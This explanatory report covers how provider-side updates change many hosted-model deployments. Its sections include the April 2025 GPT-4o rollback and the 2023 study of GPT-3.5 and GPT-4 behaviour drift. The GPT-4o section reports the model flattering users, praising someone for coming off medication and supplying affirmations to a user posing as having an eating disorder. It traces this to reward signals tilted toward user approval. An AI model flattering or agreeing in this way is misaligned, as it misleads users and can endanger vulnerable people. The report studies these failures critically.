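# Provider-side model updates that change many AI applications at once

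## What can a model provider change beneath an application?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Most businesses that use such a model do not own it. They send text over the internet to a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs the model on its own machines, and get text back. A business or developer that builds on the model is an operator, and each application or configuration that uses the model is a deployment. One provider's model can be used in thousands of deployments at once, such as a shop's support assistant, a bank's document search and a tool for writing code.

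A provider-side update is a change a provider makes to the model, or to the software around it, while the operators' own work stays the same. Deployments share the provider's model and software, so one change can alter many of them at once. Researchers and the companies have documented three episodes in some detail: shifts in ChatGPT's answers during 2023, OpenAI's update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, and a series of faults in Anthropic's serving software in August and September 2025. None of the three reached every deployment. How far a change spreads depends a good deal on which part of the service the provider changes.

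### One request, from question to reply

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant on a hosted model, and a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived cracked. The shop's program puts a system prompt before the customer's message, with standing instructions to be polite, offer refunds within thirty days, and pass anything above £100 to a member of staff. It may also add the customer's order record. It then specifies a model, sets a few options, and sends everything to the provider through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. The shop, as the operator, controls everything its program adds and can keep a log of it. If the assistant starts refusing refunds because someone edited the thirty-day rule, the shop can find the edit.

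After that point, the provider is in control. Its software first determines which model the request is for. The model name may identify a snapshot, which is a fixed version of the model, or it may be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot. Requesting a specific snapshot instead of an alias is called pinning. The format of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a fixed snapshot.

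A router then sends the request to a group of machines, and in some services it also selects the model. The shop would probably not notice a change in routing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found none that discloses in its API replies which route a request took. The replies do include a model name, but the provider supplies it, and outsiders have no public way to check it against the weights and settings in use.

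A provider can also change its filters. These are classifiers, smaller AI systems that pick out requests the provider does not want answered. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that automated checks run on every request to Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, and block requests about attack software and laboratory methods in biology, among other things. The provider decides what the checks block, and they might stop some requests from a shop that sells laboratory glassware. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a request is blocked, the operator receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and the name of the policy area.

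Other interventions leave no such mark. The provider may add its own system prompt, which the shop usually cannot read. Willison (2026) quoted the system card (the safety report that Anthropic publishes with a model) for Fable 5 on a further set of safeguards, aimed at work on frontier AI models. On those requests, Anthropic could modify the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or apply slightly retrained weights, and the user would see what looked like an ordinary answer. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company soon apologised and decided to make the safeguards visible. The episode is still good evidence that a provider has the technical means to weaken its answers to selected requests with no sign in the reply.

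The text then goes to the serving code, the software that runs the model and returns its output. This code splits the text into tokens, chunks that average about four characters in English. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which is six tokens. The code then runs the text's tokens through the weights, the learned numbers that define the model.

A model's weights are produced by training in stages. In the first, long stage, the model learns to continue text using an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then uses chosen examples and ratings to shape how warmly the model answers, how long its answers are, and what it refuses. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Some providers sell it to operators, so the shop might have a version trained on its own past conversations, but the provider still holds and runs those weights. If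 the provider replaces the weights but keeps the same model name, the shop has no file to compare with yesterday's and can only notice that the answers are different.

The weights produce a list of probabilities, one for every token that could come next. For the first word of the kettle reply, the list might give "Yes" 60%, "Sorry" 30% and everything else 10%. Serving code picks one token, adds it to the text and goes through the weights again for the next, until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature affects the pick. Near zero, the code almost always takes "Yes", and higher values make "Sorry" more likely. Many models let the operator set the temperature, but GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at its release in September 2026, accepts no custom value, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The provider controls the rest of the selection code and the precision of the arithmetic,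 and a fault in either can spoil the replies even when the weights are good.

Random sampling also makes changes hard to spot, because the same prompt can produce different replies even when nothing has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this to suggest a silent change in Anthropic's infrastructure. That is possible, but chance would explain the failure about as well, because they ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand through a web page, and also found that identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

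OpenAI gives operators slightly more information through system_fingerprint, a field in some API replies that OpenAI defines as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other configuration. The value changes when the operator alters its own settings, or when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. The shop can learn from a new value that something changed, but not what changed or whether it made refund handling worse.

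The provider may filter the finished text again before sending it. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also runs checks alongside some longer tasks, and these can stop a conversation for review. The reply then goes back to the shop, whose program can test it, trim it or pass it to a member of staff before the customer reads anything. The operator controls this step, which is its only chance to catch a bad answer after the provider has produced it.

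### Three layers of change, and the silent update

Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes a provider can make after release into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the weights. The provider may post-train the model again, distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it), or quantize it (store the weights with fewer digits to save memory). System-layer changes alter what surrounds the weights, including system prompts, classifiers, routing, the tools and documents the model can draw on, the code that splits text into tokens, and the amount of computation each answer may use. The surface layer is where people use the model, such as a chatbot or an API. These can behave differently under one model name, and a chatbot can switch models partway through a conversation.

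Changes to these layers do not all reach the same deployments. The kettle shop calls the API, so a change to the standing instructions of the provider's own chatbot does not affect it. If the provider puts new weights behind an alias that the shop calls, the shop gets the new behaviour along with everyone else on that alias. Behaviour can also depend on the host. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default and OpenAI's own API does not, so two operators using the same OpenAI model can get different behaviour even before either writes any instructions.

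In their main definition, Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it "materially affects" how a system already in service behaves towards its users and the provider has not disclosed it to the public. When they score providers, they count a change as disclosed only if the provider links it to a specific named version and an effective date. If a provider announces only a "more helpful" assistant, an operator whose application has started issuing strange refunds cannot tell whether the update had anything to do with them. Abraham and Bucknall criticise regulators for using "materially" without a threshold, but their own definition has the same gap. They sketch some tests that might fill it and leave the calibration open.

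The return of Fable 5 is a clear case of an announced change. Anthropic had suspended the model on 12 June 2026, after the US government put export controls on it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day before the model returned on 1 July, described a new safety classifier. The classifier blocked a reported method of getting round the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic said that it would notify users when a request was blocked and send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The weights had not changed. An operator with a coding assistant on Fable 5 could therefore see refusals in July that it had not seen in early June, and could look up the reason, the model and the date.

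On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make it less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction made the assistant's code worse. Anthropic removed it on 20 April and explained the problem publicly on 23 April. Two other changes had been affecting different portions of traffic on different schedules, so users' complaints were inconsistent. If Anthropic gave no notice with a version and date on the 16th, the update was silent while it was live and disclosed only afterward. The API and the weights were unchanged, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), so the kettle shop would have noticed nothing.

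A change is silent in this sense if it is not publicly disclosed. The hidden safeguards in Fable 5 were not silent, because Anthropic described them in a document published at launch, although no single reply would have revealed them.

### Why a hosted model is unlike a software library

A hosted model differs from a software library in how updates reach an application. A library is a package of ready-made code, for tasks such as reading dates or charging cards, that a developer copies into an application. If the shop uses version 2.3 of a library and version 2.4 comes out, the shop's copy works as before until someone there changes the version number, runs the tests and releases the result. Chishti and colleagues center their comparison on the fact that changes in an ordinary software supply chain carry version numbers, and that developers test and adopt them explicitly. Other operators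 upgrade at different times, or never, so a faulty release can affect a few early adopters while the rest still have time to hear about it.

A shop that uses a hosted model has no copy of its own, so each customer's question runs on whatever the provider is serving at that moment. A provider's update can therefore reach the shop's customers on the day it is released, even if no one at the shop has tested it.

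A provider can also fix a model without operators having to install anything. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had made two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, worse at understanding pictures. Operators received the fix under the same model names. If the bug had been in a software library, some of them would have kept running the faulty version for years. OpenAI still advised operators who send images to rerun their evaluations, so their testing came after the change.

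Online services were changing beneath their users before language models existed, as Chishti and colleagues accept. They argue that other services typically come with versions and a service agreement, whereas a language model's provider supplies no specification of its behaviour that an operator could test against. Pinning gives a hosted model something like a version number, but it covers less than a library's version number does. Anthropic promises that the weights behind a model ID will stay fixed, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can still change. It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor.

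Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, read the public terms and documentation of five providers and one hosting platform and found no clause that guarantees a stable model. Customers may leave, but they have no contractual right to keep the model they tested. One person coded the documents with a language model's help, and may have missed a clause. Facchini's argument rightly leaves out operators that run a model's weights on their own machines, because they, like the library user, decide when the model changes.

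For operators that rent a model, tracing the path of a request shows what could happen but gives little indication of scale. New weights behind a popular alias might alter every caller's answers on the same day. A routing fault might spoil one request in a hundred, and a stricter classifier could severely disrupt a security firm's application without affecting the kettle shop's. Only recorded cases can show how many deployments change when something changes on the provider's side, how soon, and in what way.

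## What happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025?

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI had put it there in May 2024 and kept retraining it, with five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year. The April 2025 update made the model flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user when an accurate or sensible answer would do neither.

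### From release to rollback

The dates here come from OpenAI's post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), he also conceded that the model "glazes too much" (flatters users) and promised a fix. OpenAI's staff watched usage and feedback for two days, then changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. Free users got the older version first and paying users got it later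 on 29 April, so some people had the update for as long as five days.

OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The number who received a flattering answer must be smaller, because some subscribers had chosen a different model and many weekly users would not have opened ChatGPT while the update was live. OpenAI gave no closer figure in either post.

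The rollback did not rid ChatGPT of sycophancy. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) draw on a New York Times investigation that interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that staff called the April version HH and replaced it with GG, a version from late March. GG was sycophantic too, but OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. This fits Altman's public complaint about "the last couple of" updates. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says instead that ChatGPT went back to a snapshot from November 2024. The Times's account is probably the right one, since a November snapshot is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it restored the previous version. The company had updated GPT-4o in January and again in March.

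### How the training came to favour flattery

OpenAI says the April update involved new post-training, which changes the model's weights. It changed the system prompt only on the Sunday night, as a quick way to reduce the harm, and Willison (2025) called that patch a temporary fix. Some secondhand accounts, including Glitchwire's, confuse the patch with the update and describe the update as a system prompt change. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out at the time that once training has built sycophancy into the weights, a new instruction cannot simply switch it off.

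In post-training, OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of good responses written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, reward signals score the responses, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

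An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that last decision. Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves only soggy cereal. One candidate reply warns that few people would pay for it, and another calls the idea brilliant. The main reward signal gives the warning 8 points and the praise 4. A second signal, which reflects what users tend to like, gives the warning 3 and the praise 9. If only the main signal counts, the warning wins by 8 to 4. If the second signal has a quarter of the weight, the warning still wins, by 6.75 to 5.25. If it has half, the praise wins by 6.5 to 5.5, and training now pushes the model towards praise. Two separate changes that each moved a quarter of the weight would both look harmless when tested alone. Combined, they would produce a flatterer. (One user did put the soggy cereal café to the April version, as a joke, and ChatGPT replied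 that it "has potential".)

According to OpenAI's account of its mistake, the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that users' ratings probably made the shift larger, because people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

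OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not identify the primary signal or give any weights in the post. It also did not describe retraining the model with one ingredient left out, which would help show whether the thumbs data was the main cause or a minor one. In its first post, OpenAI had more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The Times's sources also say that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

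It isn't clear how new the use of ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using them in this way for the first time, since it had collected them for a couple of years. Yet in its first post, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Both accounts can be true if earlier updates used the ratings differently, but OpenAI did not explain the difference.

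The role of ChatGPT's memory, which can carry information from earlier conversations into later ones, is even less certain. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why OpenAI's checks did not stop the release

Lambert (2025) argued in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the episode was far more than a problem of training method. The launch decision supports his view, because bad training produces only a bad candidate model, and OpenAI had several chances to reject this one before launch.

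OpenAI first checked the update with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts that staff run before release. These covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Separate safety evaluations mainly covered misuse by malicious users and, to a lesser extent, high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of its release process.

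OpenAI then ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Four employees told the Times that HH was the standout among a handful of candidates. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and also counted those ratings in its A/B tests. Flattering answers could therefore do well in both, which made the tests poorly suited to exposing the fault. A larger trial of the same kind might only have made OpenAI more confident.

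OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk with each new model before launch, a step it informally calls a "vibe check", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought the new model, HH, tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised users too much. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

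In its post, OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Slack discussion may have taken place outside the formal testing, in which case both accounts could be accurate. But if the Times's sources are right, some staff had correctly diagnosed the fault before release. Either way, OpenAI knew of the doubts, weighed them against the good numbers and released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

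Steven Adler, who had led testing for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, thought the company should certainly have had a test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and researchers there had also found that training on human feedback does not remove sycophancy and may encourage it. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler goes further and asks what such a test would have shown if OpenAI had run it, which seems the better question. A sycophancy score would have quantified what the testers felt, but someone would still have had to give it more weight than the model's popularity.

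### What users received

Users began complaining right away, and many of their screenshots were comic. In one, ChatGPT reassured a user who claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the cost of three cows and two cats. Other replies were more worrying. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) relays a BBC report about a Reddit screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of a user for coming off medication. Fortune described an enthusiastic reply to someone who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Bloomberg reported that when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them.

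Replies like these are good evidence that the updated model could give dangerous answers, but not of how often it did. People share the most striking examples, and their screenshots seldom include the custom instructions or earlier conversation that helped produce the reply. The replies also don't show how the March version would have answered the same prompts.

The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The April update cannot account for all of these cases, because it was live for less than a week and the investigation covers months of use. At least one of the fatal cases involved conversations that began in March, before the update. If sycophancy contributed to these cases, the versions before and after the update matter too, including the one OpenAI restored.

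Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a proper comparison, which would run the same prompts many times on the March version, the April version and the version that followed the rollback. Outsiders cannot run one now because OpenAI does not offer access to those versions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI's newest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o dates from 20 November 2024. Later versions were available only temporarily, under names that OpenAI could redirect to other versions. The evidence for the size of the April change therefore consists of OpenAI's description ("noticeably more sycophantic"), employees' recollections and users' screenshots.

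### Which deployments changed

OpenAI consistently describes the update as one to GPT-4o "in ChatGPT", where people using the model could not decline it. In the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's user forum, one person asked to be able to read about a change and then accept or defer it, as with a Windows update. Another replied that the app is only a portal to the service and that users do not choose which revision of GPT-4o they use.

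For operators who called GPT-4o through the API, the effect of the update depended on the model name they used. The plain name gpt-4o was an alias that in early 2025 still pointed to a snapshot from August 2024, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. Other operators called dated snapshots directly, and the newest of those was from November 2024. None of these names led to weights from 2025. If the kettle shop had built its support assistant on one of them, its refund replies would have been the same on 26 April as the week before, though its staff might have noticed ChatGPT praising their emails too much.

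Another alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, was meant to give developers the model then running in ChatGPT, but the evidence conflicts on whether it served the 25 April update. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the 27 March 2025 version as available in the API under this alias, but the entry for 25 April has no such line. On the day of the April release, Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that developers could not yet reach the new version through the API. A day later, The Decoder wrote that chatgpt-4o-latest "continues to point to the most recent ChatGPT model".

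Neowin's statement is about this particular release, whereas The Decoder's reads more like a description of what the alias normally did. This difference and OpenAI's silence about the API in April make it more likely that the alias never carried the update, though neither of OpenAI's two posts settles the question. If Neowin was right, its word "yet" suggests that operators using this alias may have avoided the update only because OpenAI withdrew it before extending it to them.

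Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and files. Those that ran on GPT-4o presumably received the new weights along with the rest of ChatGPT, but OpenAI's posts do not mention them.

Users could still give ChatGPT custom instructions, which are standing preferences, and OpenAI recommended them as a way to shape its behaviour. How well they worked against the April version is unknown. On the forum, one user found that asking to be challenged changed the answers immediately, while another had tried to correct the cheerleading by prompting and failed. ChatGPT's memory feature also remained in use, and the update had changed when it saved memories. Rolling back the model would not by itself have removed the memories saved during those days, and OpenAI did not say what happened to them.

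This update was confined to ChatGPT, but others have not been. OpenAI changed the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and of GPT-5.5 Instant that May, and its notes listed both updates as applying to ChatGPT and the API.

### Two explanations and a list of promises

OpenAI published its first explanation on the night of 29 April. Willison found it "relatively thin", though he thought it remarkable that OpenAI had published a formal post about a fault in a chatbot's personality. The post included the admission about short-term feedback but nothing about the A/B tests or the overruled testers. One user on the forum objected that a post on Twitter was no substitute for an account of how the model had changed from day to day. Another suggested that OpenAI label significant updates as minor versions, so that people could stay on a stable one. A third had wondered whether the problem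 was "just me" and was relieved to learn of the fault.

OpenAI gave users poor notice of the update. In its release note of 25 April, it told them that it had improved how GPT-4o saves memories and solves problems in science and maths, and that "subtle changes" had made the model more proactive. Nobody could have predicted the flattery from this. The note also falls short of Abraham and Bucknall's test for disclosure, since it has a date but no name more specific than GPT-4o.

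In its notes for August 2024, OpenAI said it would like to tell users exactly how responses had changed, but that how to measure and communicate such changes was still being researched. That may be a fair excuse for being vague about small differences in style, but it's a weak one for not mentioning doubts that OpenAI's own testers had raised.

The post of 2 May was a much fuller reply, and Willison compared it to a good engineering report on a service outage. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It also committed itself to changes in how it approves a model:

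- Problems of behaviour, including hallucination (confident false statements), deception, unreliability and personality, would be able to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- Sycophancy evaluations would become part of the deployment process, alongside broader offline evaluations and better A/B tests.
- Spot checks by staff would count for more in the final decision, and in some cases volunteers would try a version before its release.
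- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and explain their known limitations.

The first commitment matters most, because it addresses the decision that failed. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check, since a launch that OpenAI blocks leaves no public trace. The last commitment is easy to check, and the record is mixed. A June 2025 note on ChatGPT's voice mode lists lower audio quality and occasional unintended sounds as known limitations. But OpenAI's notes list five updates to its Instant chat models between January and May 2026, several of them to tone and style, and none of the five entries mentions a known limitation. OpenAI now announces such updates, but it mostly describes the improvements.

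One later incident suggests that OpenAI became quicker at detecting problems with its updates. In June 2025 it withdrew another update, a new snapshot of the smaller model o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. This time, OpenAI's own automated monitoring had detected the problem, a rise in content flags.

### Testing for sycophancy after the rollback

The Times reports that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests when it released HH, and that the failure made the work urgent. Some results appeared with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists a sycophancy score for GPT-5 models on an offline evaluation set. It also lists a change of −0.69 in the prevalence of sycophancy among free users in early A/B tests, presumably a fall of 69%. The size of the fall deserves caution because the listing is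 secondhand and doesn't name the model used for comparison. More importantly, the A/B test measured sycophancy itself, whereas in April OpenAI had in effect tested whether users liked the answers, which a flattering model could pass easily.

In the weeks after the incident, outside researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford produced a sycophancy benchmark called Elephant, and VentureBeat reported that they found sycophancy in every model they examined. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface and found that GPT-5 pushed back against the user more often and behaved sycophantically less often. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and was more likely to flatter or agree than to push back.

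The same researchers also ran 14 prompts through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with a mid-August test of the same prompts. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, but GPT-5's pattern of behaviour had completely reversed. Differences between the two testing set-ups might explain part of that, but they should have affected GPT-4o as well.

OpenAI also still had commercial reasons to please users. In October 2025, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Whether users came back daily was one of the measures on which HH had done so well in April.

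## How much did ChatGPT's behaviour change during 2023?

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI's API offered March and June snapshots of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. Developers could put the same question to both versions of a model, a comparison outsiders can no longer make for GPT-4o before and after its April 2025 update. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the snapshots on several thousand questions and found large differences, some on tasks as simple as telling a prime number from a composite one.

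The first version of the paper came out in July 2023 and covered four tasks. A revised version in October covered eight and corrected a serious flaw in the test that had made the paper famous. The paper had appeared in the Harvard Data Science Review by March 2024, according to a notice on a library news site (Price, *Journal Article*, 2024).

Chen and colleagues queried the API rather than the chatbot, although their paper's title refers to ChatGPT. They sent each prompt as a plain user message, left the system prompt at its default, and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation. For every task they recorded a score, the length of the replies, and the mismatch, which is how often two versions of a model gave different final answers to the same prompt. In the scores below, some rows give the share of correct answers and others give the share of questions the model answered.

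| Task (number of prompts, where stated) | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000) | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers (500) | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered (100) | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Opinion questions answered (1,506) | 97.6% to 22.1% | up 2 points |
| Code that runs as delivered (50) | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
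| LangChain agent, exact answers | 1.2% to 37.8% | down almost 9 points |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% to 82.4% | down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | up about 2 points | up about 2 points |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed in opposite directions on five of the eight tasks, so an operator using GPT-3.5 could have learned little from the complaints of an operator using GPT-4.

### What was different about the answers

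The prompts for the two maths tasks included an instruction to think step by step before answering, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. It often helps because the model can use its written working to choose the final answer. On the prime-number task, the March version of GPT-4 followed this instruction and wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version averaged 3.9, about the length of "[No]".

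Most of the fall happened because GPT-4 stopped showing its working. When Chen and colleagues dropped the instruction to think step by step, its score fell much less, from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June. The pattern was clearer when the model had to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1 + 9 = 10 and 1 + 0 = 1. On this task, GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction but rose slightly without it, from 27.0% to 32.0%.

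GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number questions because in June it reasoned before answering. In March it tended to answer "[No]" first and reason afterwards, so its official answer could be wrong even when its reasoning reached the right conclusion.

The opinion questions were multiple-choice questions from public polls. One asked about the future importance of the United States in the world. In March GPT-4 answered that the country's importance would decline, but in June it replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions. This change would have made GPT-4 nearly useless to a company that used it to simulate survey respondents, but it might have pleased a bank that wanted its assistant to stay out of politics. GPT-4's average reply to sensitive questions also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals.

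The coding test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programming exercises automatically. The prompt asked for code only, and the researchers submitted each reply unedited. LeetCode accepted 26 of GPT-4's 50 replies in March and 5 in June. The June version had begun to wrap its programs in the marks that chat windows use to format code, which stopped the programs from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the non-code text, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%. With only 50 problems, luck could explain part of that gain, but it is unlikely to explain the fall from 26 to 5. Operators whose software ran the replies directly would have seen most of them fail, while those whose software already removed stray text would probably have seen a small improvement.

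The agent test comes closest to a real deployment. It used a ready-made agent from LangChain, a popular open-source framework for building applications on language models. The agent searches Wikipedia in several steps to answer questions that need more than one fact. Chen and colleagues kept its code and prompts fixed and changed only the model version. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8% with GPT-4 and fell by almost nine percentage points with GPT-3.5. For both models, more than 80% of the final answers differed between the two versions.

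The format that the agent required is part of the explanation. The agent could read a reply only if the model named an action and then gave some text. When one question asked whether two people were Democrats or Republicans, the March version of GPT-4 found that both were Democrats but put the answer in the wrong form, so the agent returned an error message. An operator who tried this agent in March would have concluded that GPT-4 was very bad at the task. In July, the same operator could have run the agent unchanged and found that it answered more than a third of the questions.

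"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" proposed that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and tested this with simple commands. When GPT-4 was asked for a yes or no in square brackets, the share of compliant replies fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June. The June version did use the brackets, but it also capitalised the first letter, which the test counted as a failure. A human reader would barely notice the difference, but a program that looks for an exact match would fail nearly every time. On three simple formatting commands, such as adding a comma to each word, compliance moved by four percentage points at most. It fell much further for some pairs of commands given together, by 24 points in one case. The theory fits the results for the maths and opinion questions well, but not those for the agent, where it was the March version that ignored the required format.

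### Had GPT-4 become less capable?

The paper did not claim that GPT-4 was getting worse, but many people read its first version as proof that it was. Users had suspected a decline for months, and some believed OpenAI was cutting quality to save money, which OpenAI denied. In *Scientific American*'s "Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time", co-author Zou said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was improving or declining in general.

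Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the public interpretation of the study confused capability with behaviour. A model's capabilities are what it can do given a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with the prompt it receives. Capabilities come from the long first stage of training, which costs too much to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and done regularly, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. So one would expect behaviour to shift between versions while capabilities stay roughly the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor found nothing in the study to suggest otherwise.

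Their main example was the prime-number test. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, but all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A program that always answers "composite" would score 0% on that test, and one that always answers "prime" would score 100%. If 500 composite numbers were added, both programs would score 50%. A model that merely switched its default guess from "prime" to "composite" would therefore seem to collapse on the first test, but its score on the second wouldn't change.

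Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers of their own. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called them prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. The researchers judged all four snapshots "equally awful". They also noticed that the March version of GPT-4 often listed the divisors to try, then gave an answer without dividing by any of them.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in their revision, and the fall in GPT-4's accuracy from 84.0% to 51.1% was measured on this larger test. The June result supports the critics. GPT-4 called 98.7% of all the numbers composite (the paper misprints the sum as 99.7%), so it scored about the same as a program that always gives that answer.

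The two teams tested different composites, which may explain why the March score of 84.0% seems at odds with "equally awful". Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and discarded any product with a factor below 30, so the last digit would not reveal that a number was composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a five. A rule that calls numbers with those endings composite and everything else prime would get all of the primes right and about 67% of the composites, or roughly 84% overall, which is almost exactly GPT-4's score. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used the rule. When the researchers read its working on eight numbers, they found mostly sound logic and seven correct conclusions. But a score of 84% on this test is not evidence that a model can check whether a hard number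 is prime.

The critics' case also has a gap, because the paper's lack of evidence that GPT-4 lost a capability does not show that GPT-4 kept it. A direct test would look for another prompt that made the June version write out its steps, then score it on the happy numbers, where writing out the steps had helped the March version so much. Neither side reports trying this. The coding test does give some direct evidence that, apart from the unwanted formatting, the June version was at least as capable as before.

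Nobody outside OpenAI knows why the replies changed. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that the later fine-tuning data might have contained fewer primes. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested that limits meant to make GPT-4 safer had also made it less talkative. Both were guessing, and OpenAI declined to comment on the paper.

The dispute matters less to operators than it might seem. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a change in behaviour can damage an application as much as a lost capability. Operators find prompts that work by trial and error, and a prompt that suited the March version may fail with the June version, even if a different prompt would work just as well. Vishal Misra, who had built data interfaces on GPT, described the result to Scientific American: "your whole application that you built on top starts misbehaving."

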